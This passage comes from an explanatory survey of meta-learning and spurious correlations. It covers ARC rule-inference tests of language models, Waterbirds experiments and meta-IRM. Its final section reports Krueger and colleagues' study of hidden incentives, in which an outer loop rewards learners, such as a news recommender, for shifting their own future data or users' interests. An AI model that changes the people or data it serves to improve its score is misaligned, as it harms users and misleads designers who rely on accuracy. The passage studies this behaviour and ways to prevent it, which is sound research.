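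Training can also reward an agent for representing a task in the terms that people use. This doesn't require anyone to identify the misleading features, unlike training a learner to ignore particular spurious features, which the next section discusses. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on 4 × 4 boards in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*.

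This time people made the main set of boards in place of the network. Each person saw a board with one tile hidden and chose the colour that would make the board look as though "a very simple rule" had produced it. The next person did the same with another tile. The researchers used the 500 most common results and made matched control boards with a network, as before. They trained agents only on the human-made boards. An ordinary agent still did better on the control boards, which it had never trained on, than on new human-made boards.

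The researchers then gave the agent a second job during training, which was to predict a list of numbers $\psi$ that summarised a description of the hidden board. With $\hat\psi$ as the agent's prediction, the objective became

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{game}} + c\,\lVert\hat{\psi}-\psi\rVert^2$$

apart from a constant scaling factor, where $c$ sets the importance of the second job. Some descriptions came from people, who wrote things like "U shape". Others were lists of the row and column of every red tile. The researchers also used programs that draw the board, with or without a library of subroutines built from parts that kept recurring.

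| What the agent also predicted | Where it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Control boards |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
| Lists of red tiles | Control boards |
| People's descriptions | Human-made boards |
| Programs without a library | No significant difference |
| Programs with a library | Human-made boards |

The lists contain all the information needed to draw the board, so extra information alone can't explain the effect of people's descriptions. The researchers attribute it to abstraction, since a phrase such as "U shape" and a library subroutine both compress a pattern that recurs on many boards. But the results show only that the boards the agents found easy became more like those people find easy, not that the agents used a rule.

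People's descriptions also made the agent worse at the control boards. That counts as success if the goal is to resemble people, but it would be a drawback if deployment tasks resembled the control boards. Collecting descriptions is also expensive, since each board had nine to twelve. The programs required the researchers to design a small programming language for this particular game.

### Other architectures and richer tasks

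In the original paper, Kumar and colleagues say that another architecture might still meta-learn a bias towards rules, or a simple one might if its training tasks were rich enough, though they warn that this could take an infeasible amount of data. Later work supports the importance of architecture but is less clear about the need for more varied tasks.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, used MAML to train LSTMs on artificial languages, which are sets of strings such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". They found no clear difference in later learning between LSTMs trained mostly on simple languages and those trained mostly on complex ones, though there should have been one if the training distribution had become the learner's prior. Training on a single language could help as much as training on 5,000, as long as that language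 required something like counting.

The same training did not help GRUs, a similar type of recurrent network that earlier work had found unable to learn to count. Goodale and colleagues conclude from the networks' performance that the LSTMs had acquired reusable mechanisms such as counters, but they did not look for counters inside the networks. Still, the results suggest that a meta-learner may acquire a useful component without learning either the designer's rule or a faithful copy of the task statistics.

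*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for transformers. In each task, an object's shape, its colour and the presence of a certain neighbour each determine a change to the object. For example, L-shaped objects might move down and green objects might flip over. The context shows these cues singly and in pairs, and the query combines all three. The change each cue determines varies from task to task, so the network has to use the context, as with the shuffled labels in the previous section.

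A transformer with only 5.7 million parameters learned to handle new combinations of basic changes, each of which it had seen in training. It beat GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, and matched a specialised model with 8 billion parameters. The comparison favours the small transformer because it had trained on about 83,000 sets of puzzles in this format. The result shows that meta-learning can produce a general way of combining familiar parts, but without matched controls we can't rule out that statistical traces helped.

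### Do large language models find the intended rule?

Large language models have trained on far richer material than any of these agents. Researchers often test whether these models can infer rules with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which show a few grids before and after some change and ask for the result on a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models simpler puzzles of this type and asked for the rule as well as the answer. OpenAI's o3 answered about 76% correctly, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct answers came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% for people.

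In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, then by the arbitrary number for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The human figure is less certain, because about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. People also worked from pictures, while the models worked from numbers. When the models were given pictures, they found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the rule.

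Later models have the same kind of gap. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write each puzzle's rule as a program, recognise examples of it, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from a result. The models solved 63% to 89% of the original puzzles but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

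Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each independent test would pass them all only 59% of the time. The study has no human scores on the five tests, and most of the models ran with low reasoning effort. However, the models also contradicted rules they had stated correctly, which is harder to explain as a failure to find the rule.

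Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested whether models could apply one rule repeatedly. For each of 1,600 new puzzles, they gave models three examples and then ten grids to solve. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It may often have found a rule that works on only some grids. Execution errors could also contribute to the gap, because a model that knows the rule and applies it correctly 90% of the time would solve all ten grids in only 35% of puzzles.

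The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on these puzzles. It solved all ten grids in 2% of puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when given 24. With only three examples, a network often seems to end up with a partial rule or a shortcut that more examples would rule out.

There is also some evidence of abstraction inside the language models. In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tended to have similar internal representations. A puzzle's representation was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure fell only to 72% when the researchers compared puzzles that looked alike. They did not establish that the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

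Other kinds of test also give mixed results. *Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (2025) reports that people recalled new sequences faster after practising on sequences with the same abstract variables, while the language models tested did not benefit from them. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) describes invented languages whose rules go against common patterns in ordinary text. Several language models moved towards what the rules required and sometimes translated complex sentences exactly. Familiar patterns would often have led them to the wrong answer, so this is good evidence that language models can follow an abstract rule. But the models were told the rules in words, whereas the agents in the tile game had to discover theirs from examples.

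## Can a learner be trained to ignore spurious features it has not met?

A developer who knows that a feature is spurious can train a learner to ignore it. But developers discover many spurious features only after a system fails. To handle these, a learner would need the more general skill of working out from context which features are spurious and relying on the others. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested whether meta-learning can give a transformer this skill.

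### Birds and their backgrounds

The main experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of images that place photographed birds on land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background alone. In the test set, all four combinations of bird and background are equally common. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination the learner classifies worst. For a learner that relies on the background, that will be waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

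A pretrained image network, DINOv2, turns each picture into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The transformer reads up to 512 embeddings with their labels, then predicts the label of one more. In each context, 10% of the birds of each kind have the wrong background. A full context therefore has about 25 waterbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water, which are evidence that the background is unreliable.

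The researchers began with ordinary in-context training, which takes both the context and the queries from the training set. The transformer's worst-group accuracy was 87.0% with four context examples and 84.8% with 512, so it was ignoring the context. Every sequence had the same task, which let the transformer memorise the solution in its weights. This training also rewards using the background, because the background predicts the label equally well in the context and the queries.

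### Changing the inputs and the queries

To make the context necessary, the researchers shuffled the order of the 768 numbers, using the same shuffle for all images in a sequence and a different one for each new sequence. Waterbirds are then represented differently in every sequence, so the transformer has to learn from the context how to recognize them. With shuffling, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.9% with four examples to 92.6% with 512.

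They kept the correlation in the context but made all four combinations of bird and background equally common among the queries. A learner that follows the background gets only half of these queries right, so each sequence simulates the shift the learner will face in the test. The researchers also placed a query after every context example and prevented later parts of the sequence from using it, so that a single sequence could train the transformer at every context length.

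On Waterbirds, the balanced queries added nothing to the effect of shuffling, probably because DINOv2 represents backgrounds only weakly. A linear classifier trained on 512 embeddings identified the background about 65% of the time and the kind of bird about 95% of the time. The researchers therefore made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, by adding a fixed vector to the embeddings of pictures with one background and subtracting it from the embeddings of pictures with the other. The vector was as long as the average embedding, and a linear classifier could then identify the background every time.

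This table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-severe:

| Method | 32 examples | 128 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary in-context training | 79.4% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Shuffled inputs | 58.4% | 74.3% | 77.5% |
| Balanced queries | 81.4% | 81.7% | 82.1% |
| Shuffled inputs and balanced queries | 81.9% | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| Standard training on the context | 35.3% | 45.8% | 75.7% |
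| GroupDRO on the context | 17.6% | 65.1% | 86.9% |

Neither change achieved much on its own. Shuffling made the transformer use the context, but the transformer then learned from the context to rely on the background. Balanced queries had little effect on a transformer that could still memorise the training set.

GroupDRO is a conventional method that trains a classifier to do well on its worst group, so it needs a background label for every training example. The transformer with both changes beat it at every context length, but GroupDRO trained only on the context, while the transformer had already trained on two million sequences from the full training set, with the backgrounds labelled so that the researchers could balance the queries. On ordinary Waterbirds, GroupDRO reached 92.4% when it trained on the full training set, and the transformer reached 92.0% with 512 examples. The transformer's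 large lead with short contexts therefore mostly reflects what it had learned about this problem beforehand.

The results on other data were mixed. The transformer scored 68.5% at recognising blond hair when the spurious feature was the person's sex, compared with 61.5% for GroupDRO and 49.9% for standard training. On a language task where words such as "never" were the spurious feature, all three scored between 87% and 88%.

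### Ignoring one feature or detecting any

The transformer might have learned to detect spurious features, or only to ignore this background. To find out which, the researchers gave other tasks to the version trained on ordinary Waterbirds with both changes.

The learner did well on tasks without a planted spurious feature. It distinguished pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy after 100 examples. Swapping the two labels in Waterbirds lowered its worst-group accuracy by only about five percentage points, so it was inferring what the labels meant from the context.

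On Waterbirds-severe, however, it followed the background every time, getting 100% of the pictures with matching backgrounds right and 0% of the others, even though the contexts contained the usual counterexamples. A second test used ordinary Waterbirds but made the background the right answer and the kind of bird the spurious feature. Accuracy was 54.4% overall and 9.3% on the worst group. A learner that could detect spurious features from counterexamples should have done better on both tests.

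Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that the transformer had learned to ignore the particular spurious feature it was trained on. As evidence, they report that it predicted the background correctly only 58.5% of the time in contexts where the kind of bird gave no clue. This is weak evidence, because the linear classifier reached only about 65%. They also measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict the background from the transformer's internal layers. This accuracy fell towards the final layer in the transformer trained with both changes, but not in the one with ordinary training, which is more direct evidence that the transformer was discarding the background.

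Because the shuffling hid which numbers represented the background, the transformer must have singled it out by some property that survives shuffling. That property may be signal strength, since the background was always a weaker signal than the bird in training. A rule such as "use the stronger signal" would work in every training sequence and fail completely on Waterbirds-severe. If so, the transformer avoided a spurious correlation within the task by relying on another one across tasks.

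### Training on many spurious features

The obvious remedy is to vary the spurious feature. The researchers took 239 categories of plants and animals from iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs, and set aside 48 for testing. Each training task was to tell apart two of the other 191. To create a spurious feature, they randomly picked up to 199 of the 768 numbers that represent an image. In 10% of the images in each category, they replaced these numbers with those from images in the other category. The chosen numbers therefore usually indicated the right category, but indicated the wrong one in the altered images. Half of the queries were altered images, so the chosen numbers did not help classify the queries.

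On the held-out categories, the best version of the transformer classified 99.1% of the altered images correctly after 400 examples. GroupDRO got 99.0% and standard training 98.4%. Even a transformer whose training queries kept the correlation got 98.2%. This test barely distinguishes the methods because the planted features were too mild.

Waterbirds is a better test, because its backgrounds were a new kind of spurious feature for this transformer. With 256 examples, the transformer's worst-group accuracy was 92.2%, about the same as for a transformer trained on Waterbirds itself and better than GroupDRO's 89.8%. This version also received each context example's background as an input, as GroupDRO does, but a version without it still reached 91.1%. Training on varied spurious features had therefore prepared the transformer for one it hadn't seen.

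On Waterbirds-severe, the same transformer's worst-group accuracy was 2.3%, compared with 78.6% for GroupDRO. When the researchers varied the length of the added background vector, the transformer performed well up to about 40% of the average embedding's length. Transformers trained without shuffling did better on Waterbirds-severe, at between 57% and 64%, although they had done worse on the other tests, and the researchers don't know why.

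The varied tasks thus taught the transformer to handle a wider family of spurious features, but not to detect spurious features in general. This matches the earlier results on linear functions, where varied tasks helped only within a family. All the planted features were of one type, and the researchers suggest varying their type and strength in future work. That might change the 40% limit, but a feature outside the new range could still mislead the learner.

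Evidence from larger models is more encouraging. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 spurious correlations that cause vision-language models to misread pictures. For example, a model may say it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, despite visible sunshine. GPT-4o and human reviewers identified the misleading feature in each case, and an image generator produced ten more pictures containing it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on most of these correlations and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the held-out correlations rose from 35.2%, which is below the roughly 41% expected from guessing, to 78.4%.

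However, its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. Every picture in the fine-tuning set suggests a tempting wrong answer, so the model may partly have learned to avoid the most obvious answer. That habit would help with any misleading picture and hurt when the obvious answer is right. A higher share of misleading pictures in the fine-tuning set also raised accuracy on held-out correlations and lowered it on ordinary questions. Separating this habit from an ability to ignore spurious features would require testing whether the model can distinguish misleading pictures from ordinary ones.

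### Why one environment is not enough

Harutyunyan and colleagues note that a learner with data from only one environment generally needs labels for the spurious feature. Suppose that at one of the invented hospitals, a shadow on the lung and the scanner's mark each agree with the diagnosis in 90% of scans, and that their errors are independent. Swapping the shadow and the mark would not change the distribution of the data, so no learner could determine from these scans alone, however many it had, which will still be reliable after the hospital replaces its scanners.

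Waterbirds is easier because the bird always matches the label, while the background matches it only 90% of the time in each context. A learner can therefore choose the bird by preferring the better predictor. But this strategy would fail whenever the spurious feature predicts better, as it does in an experiment described below.

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Entangled by Design*, prove a related result for a learner that fits ridge regression to its context. Each input has a part $C$ that causes the outcome and a separate part $S$, such as an artefact of a hospital's equipment. An unmeasured factor, such as patient demographics, affects both $S$ and the outcome and so makes them correlated. The researchers measure how much the learner's predictions change when they replace $S$, relative to how much they change when they replace $C$. With unlimited context, this ratio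 is

$$\kappa\,\frac{\rho_S}{\rho_C}\cdot\frac{1+\lambda}{1+\lambda/\alpha^2}$$

Here $\rho_S$ and $\rho_C$ are the covariances of the artefact and the causal part with the outcome, $\alpha$ is the strength of the artefact in the input, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights. The constant $\kappa$ depends only on how much the replacements differ from the original values. When $\lambda$ is small, the ratio is roughly $\kappa\rho_S/\rho_C$. So if the artefact's covariance with the outcome is twice that of the causal part, the learner is about twice as sensitive to the artefact as to the causal part for changes of equal size.

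More context from the same hospital doesn't help, because it only gives a better estimate of the same two covariances. In simulations where the artefact was a strong predictor, a larger context increased the learner's reliance on it by up to 1.74 times. TabPFN, the table model discussed earlier, behaved similarly, and its relative sensitivity to the artefact closely followed $\rho_S/\rho_C$ (correlation 0.979). Vlontzos and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by 98.8% by swapping artefacts between context examples, which breaks their correlation with the outcome, but swapping requires knowing which environment each example came from.

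### Comparing environments

Environment labels are also the source of information in Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their method, meta-IRM, treats each training environment as a task for MAML, with one change. The inner loop takes a step on one environment, and the outer loop then measures the error on a different one:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} R_j\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla R_i(\theta)\big)+\lambda\sigma$$

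Here $R_i$ is the error in environment $i$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors in the sum, so the last term penalises models whose error varies between environments. The method uses the two loops only to find a single model that works in all environments, and doesn't adapt that model to the deployment environment as most uses of MAML do.

The experiment used coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicted the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

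Standard training got 16.4% right in the test, and meta-IRM got 70.4%, close to the maximum of 75% for a model that uses only shape. When both loops used the same environment, accuracy fell to 13.6%. Ignoring colour lowered accuracy under familiar conditions. Where colour was 90% reliable, meta-IRM got 70.9% and standard training got 88.6%.

Testing on a second environment can explain only part of Meta-IRM's success, because colour is a better predictor than shape in both environments. If the inner loop fits the colour rule perfectly to one environment, the rule's average cross-entropy loss in the other is 0.45, compared with 0.56 for a model that uses only shape. The outer loop's error alone would therefore favour colour. Unlike the shape model's loss, however, the colour rule's loss differs between the environments. Meta-IRM penalises such differences and stops training once they are small,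 which probably accounts for part of its success. Without the penalty, its test accuracy was 64.2%.

The method also needs the spurious correlation to vary across the training environments. If colour had been 90% reliable in both, there would have been no evidence in the data that it was spurious. With a second spurious feature, a small patch in the corner of each picture, meta-IRM's test accuracy fell to 54.5%, only slightly better than guessing.

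### Naming the misleading feature

A developer with only one environment can instead label the misleading feature in the training data. RIME, the method in *Meta Learning not to Learn* (McConnell, 2025), uses these labels to reweight the training examples so that the feature no longer predicts the answer. It then trains the network to remove information about the feature from its representation of the input. RIME doesn't need the labels after deployment.

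McConnell also shows that extra knowledge about a task can be harmful. In a simulation, each input had two measurements that mixed the right answer with a nuisance, and tasks differed by a constant added to both. Adding the two measurements cancelled the nuisance, but one was much less noisy, which encouraged the learner to rely on it alone. Giving an ordinary meta-learner the constant improved its predictions in the training environment but made them much worse in a new one, because the constant made it easier to use the cleaner measurement, which still contained the nuisance. With RIME, the constant improved predictions in both environments, as long as the step that removes the nuisance also took the constant into account. These were small tests on artificial data with a known best way to cancel the nuisance, which real problems may lack.

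Labelling features by hand is expensive, so Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers*, use a vision-language model to suggest them. The model captions each training image, and every common noun and adjective in the captions becomes a candidate. A candidate scores high for a class if the classifier's accuracy on that class differs greatly between images with and without it. The researchers then build tasks in which the correlations change between context and query. For example, the landbirds in the context might come from images with "horse" in the caption, which mostly show land, and the landbirds in the query from images with "ocean".

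On Waterbirds, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.9% without any background labels, compared with 66.4% for standard training. Switching to a classifier that compares the directions of embeddings raised accuracy to 75.5%, meta-learning on random tasks raised it to 78.7%, and the caption-based tasks added the remaining seven points. The candidates' scores mattered little, since giving every candidate the same score still produced 85.1%.

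The captions supply outside knowledge about which parts of a picture people would name separately. They can't help with a feature they omit. Zheng and colleagues warn that captioning models may struggle with specialised images, and such a model might well describe a chest X-ray without mentioning a small mark left by the scanner. The method can also treat a useful feature as spurious. If captions mention webbed feet for only some waterbirds, "webbed" becomes a candidate spurious feature, just as "ocean" does.

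### Asking people

An expert may know which tasks work alike even if nobody can list the misleading features. In Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, each training task has a position $z_t$ in a space where nearby tasks should have similar causal mechanisms. The position determines the starting assumption about the task's weights $\phi_t$:

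$$\phi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta + W z_t,\; \sigma^2 I)$$

An ordinary Bayesian meta-learner would centre every task's weights on the same $\theta$. Here the learned matrix $W$ shifts the centre, so tasks with similar causes have the most influence on a new task's weights. The system finds the new task's position from an expert's answers to a series of questions, such as whether a new disease is more like disease A or disease B. The expert doesn't need to see any data. Mäkinen and colleagues argue that these questions can't be answered from data alone when the old and new tasks come from separate datasets. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes, for example, have similar symptoms but different causes.

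In simulations, positions based on correlations worked best for new tasks close to the training tasks, while positions based on causes worked better for distant ones. Under certain conditions, causal positions provably do no worse than a shared starting point if the errors in locating the tasks are small compared with the shift.

Results on British health records show why that condition matters. The method improved predictions for two lung diseases. For heart attacks, it scored between 0.677 and 0.693 (area under the ROC curve), compared with 0.701 for a shared starting point and 0.704 for training on the new task alone. Taking the positions directly from a larger dataset, without the questions, raised the best score to 0.714, so the questioning step removed the benefit. The expert in all these experiments was simulated. Real doctors might make different errors and may share mistaken beliefs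 about what causes a disease.

People can also label examples where the candidate features disagree. In active learning, a system chooses which unlabelled examples to send to a person. In *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Chew and Wang (2026) note that existing selection methods tend to pick such examples. In their experiments, three of these methods chose counterexamples to the spurious correlation 30% to 54% of the time, while random selection did so 3.6% of the time.

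A hundred new labels have little influence if the developer just adds them to 4,500 old ones, because they then make up only 2% of the training loss. A large network can also memorise them without changing how it treats other examples. Chew and Wang therefore use each new batch as the query set of a meta-learning task. After $n$ batches, the objective is

$$L_n(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{D_0}(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_{D_i}\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L_{i-1}(\theta)\big)$$

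where $D_0$ is the original data and $D_i$ is the $i$-th new batch. Each term asks whether a training step on everything the model has learned from so far also reduces its error on the next batch. A step that strengthens the model's reliance on the background would increase its error on the counterexamples.

With 500 new Waterbirds labels chosen by one selection method, this raised accuracy on birds with the wrong background to 69.0%, from 39.1% when the labels were just added to the training set. With randomly selected examples, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 57.8%, so part of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on finding many counterexamples.

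The approach needs no list of spurious features and no environment labels, but the unlabelled data must contain counterexamples. If every scan at a hospital with a particular mark shows disease and no scan without it does, labelling more of that hospital's scans won't reveal that the mark is misleading, so the developer would need scans from somewhere else.

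## What happens when the outer loop can gain by changing the data?

In most of the examples so far, the learner did not cause the shift in its data. But a deployed system can also change the data it later receives, which Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift. One of their examples is a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because those patients had received more aggressive care. If doctors responded by treating them less aggressively, more of them would do badly and the prediction would become wrong.

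Some shifts of this kind are welcome. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so the crashes it warns of don't happen. They are worrying when a learner improves its score by changing the data in a way its designer didn't intend. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what readers like, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Its accuracy rises in both cases, so the designer can't tell from accuracy alone which has happened.

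### Incentives that stay hidden

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would adopt the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

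A recommender has an incentive to drive away readers who are harder to predict than others. Training only on the error of its current prediction doesn't reward this, because the benefit comes later. An outer loop that compares recommenders after they have affected their readers could reward it. Even then, a recommender might not drive readers away, perhaps because the effect is too hard to learn.

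This makes hidden incentives difficult to study in a realistic system, where a learner may behave well only because it is too weak to pursue them. The researchers therefore built two tiny "unit tests", in which any learner should be able to pursue the incentive once it is revealed to it.

Hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour. A recommender with no incentive to change its readers' interests may still change them, for instance by showing someone a persuasive article. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping people's interests fixed.

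### Two tests of short-sightedness

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, in every round. Both have mean 0. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1, while the variance of $y_1$ is $\sigma^2$ or 0, depending on a hidden state. The loss is squared error, so the best prediction in any single round is 0 for both numbers. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for $y_2$, the variance of $y_1$ is 0 in the next round.

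A prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and subtracts $\sigma^2$ from it in the next round, so it lowers total error in the long run if $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25. Ordinary gradient descent should not learn to make such predictions, because it adjusts each prediction using only the current round's error. A learner passes the test if its prediction for $y_2$ stays near 0.

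The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. In each round it cooperates or defects, and receives one of four rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent can't see its previous move, and its training counts only the current reward, so it should learn to defect. The test checks whether a learner designed to ignore the future really does, so cooperating counts as failure. Such a learner has no reason to sacrifice present performance for easier data later.

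### Adding an outer loop

The main outer loop in these experiments was population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst learners in a population with copies of the best. Jaderberg and colleagues designed it to optimise a network's weights and training settings together, directly on the measure the developer cares about. Here each learner trained in its own copy of the environment, and after every $T$ training steps the outer loop compared their performance on the last one. Because the outer loop copies weights as well as settings, it can preserve a behaviour that the inner loop would never have reinforced.

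Without an outer loop, gradient-based learners almost never acted on the hidden incentive in either test. With population-based training they often did, even though the inner loop and the measure of performance were the same. This failure was more common with large populations and short intervals. In the game, the researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, expecting larger ones to fail more often because they are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy.

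The effect of short intervals is harder to explain. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger et al., 2025) finds that frequent selection makes the method greedy, favouring learners that improve quickly, such as those with low learning rates, over learners that would eventually do better. One might therefore expect short intervals to favour defecting, which is rewarded immediately.

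### A longer horizon and a misleading correlation

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The simpler is that the outer loop optimises over a longer period than the inner loop. To isolate it, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, to maximise the total reward over the last $T$ rounds. Agents cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1, as this explanation predicts. The result also shows that the problem isn't specific to population-based training.

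But population-based training led to cooperation even when $T$ was 1, so that the outer loop used only a single reward. The second mechanism explains how. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so its current reward tends to be higher. The outer loop selects on this correlation between an agent's policy and the hidden state, although cooperating now does not improve the current reward.

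The paper illustrates this with five agents that always cooperate and have no inner loop. One of them switches to defecting and scores 0.5 while the others score 0, so the outer loop replaces a second agent with a copy of it. In the next round, the original defector scores −0.5 because it defected in the previous round, but the copy scores 0.5 because the previous move in its game was to cooperate. If we carry the example further, both defectors soon score −0.5, and the outer loop replaces them with copies of the cooperators.

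Short intervals may also help cooperation by giving the inner loop less time to undo it. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) analyses the opposite extreme, in which each learner's weights settle completely between selections. The weights then depend only on the learner's settings, so copied weights have no lasting effect. In the game, an inner loop with that much time would return every agent to defecting. This plausibly explains the interval's effect, but the control experiments didn't test it.

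### When pooled averages favour the worse action

A misleading correlation can also arise without any outer loop. Q-learning, another standard method, estimates the value of each action from past rewards and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In this experiment it ignored future rewards, used simple averages as its estimates, and chose at random in 10% of rounds. Half of those random choices matched its usual action, so it took the other action 5% of the time.

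The following calculation is an added illustration, not one from the paper. Suppose an agent spends one long period mostly cooperating and an equally long period mostly defecting, with 5% exploratory choices in each. Its average rewards are:

| Period | Average after cooperating | Average after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperating | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mostly defecting | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Both periods pooled | −0.095 | −0.405 |

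Defecting is better by 0.5 in each period, but cooperating looks better by 0.31 in the pooled averages. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because 95% of the agent's cooperative moves came from the period when its previous move was usually cooperative too. Keeping separate averages for each previous move would avoid the error, but the agent can't observe its previous move.

Because of the correlation, the agent doesn't settle on cooperating. While it mostly cooperates, its occasional defections earn 0.45 on average, which gradually raises its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher, the agent defects repeatedly, gets a series of −0.5 rewards, and the estimate falls again.

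In 3 of the 5 runs in the main experiment, Q-learning failed the test, cooperating in about 80% to 90% of rounds. In those runs, its value estimates for both actions stayed close to −0.07. An agent that defects in a share $d$ of rounds has an average reward of $-d/2$, so a value of −0.07 corresponds to defecting in about 14% of rounds, which matches the observed behaviour.

However, the failure depended on how the runs began. The researchers set the first previous move to "cooperate" and gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting and scoring −0.5. The agent always learned to defect without a start of this kind, but with it, 10 of 30 runs failed, including the original three. Cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 rounds instead of 3,000, though there is no proof that it would last forever.

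Later theory helps explain why the failed runs kept switching. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) covers environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as its actions. It proves that agents that learn the value of each action can only settle on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning that every action the policy takes is the best available given that policy. Defecting is the only such policy in this kind of game, because it beats cooperating by 0.5 whatever the agent usually does. The theorem assumes that exploration fades, but Krueger and colleagues kept it at 10%, so it doesn't cover these runs exactly.

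Bell and colleagues also consider it a shortcoming to miss the policy with the highest reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to build agents that evaluate whole policies. Such an agent would have good reason to cooperate with its past self, which counts as failure in the unit test. Whether cooperation is a fault depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to consider its influence on later rounds.

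### A simulated news site

To see whether the same outer loop would increase shifts in a less artificial setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, a small neural network chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. The network trains to predict the clicks.

The choice of top article affects users in two ways. The more the article interests them, the more likely they are to return, which changes who uses the site (covariate shift). Users also become more interested in its topic, which changes what a given user will click on (concept shift).

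The researchers ran 20 trials with populations of 20 networks, with and without selection every ten steps. They didn't tune any training settings, so the outer loop only replaced inaccurate networks with copies of accurate ones. Doulazmi and colleagues later found that copying alone can greatly improve performance in reinforcement learning too, because it spreads the results of lucky training runs.

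With selection, the networks improved sooner and reached higher accuracy. The user base and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the site.

Some of this extra change could come from faster learning, because a network that identifies popular articles sooner also promotes them sooner. The researchers therefore compared networks at equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, selection was associated with less shift than ordinary training, and above 60% with more. This suggests that faster learning isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out that it is, though, since accuracy is partly a result of the shift, as a narrower user base makes clicks easier to predict.

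The results also depended on the simulation's settings. They held when user types were about equally common at the start and the user base changed faster than users' interests. The researchers suspect that if interests change too abruptly, the outer loop has less to gain from changing them.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with a method called context swapping. There are $N$ learners and $N$ copies of the environment, and every learner moves to the next copy after each step. If a learner cooperates in the game, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Since population-based training compares learners, the one that cooperated has helped a competitor and lowered its own chance of being copied.

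If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the outer loop makes its next selection. Swapping also weakens the misleading correlation, because a different learner made the previous move in each learner's game.

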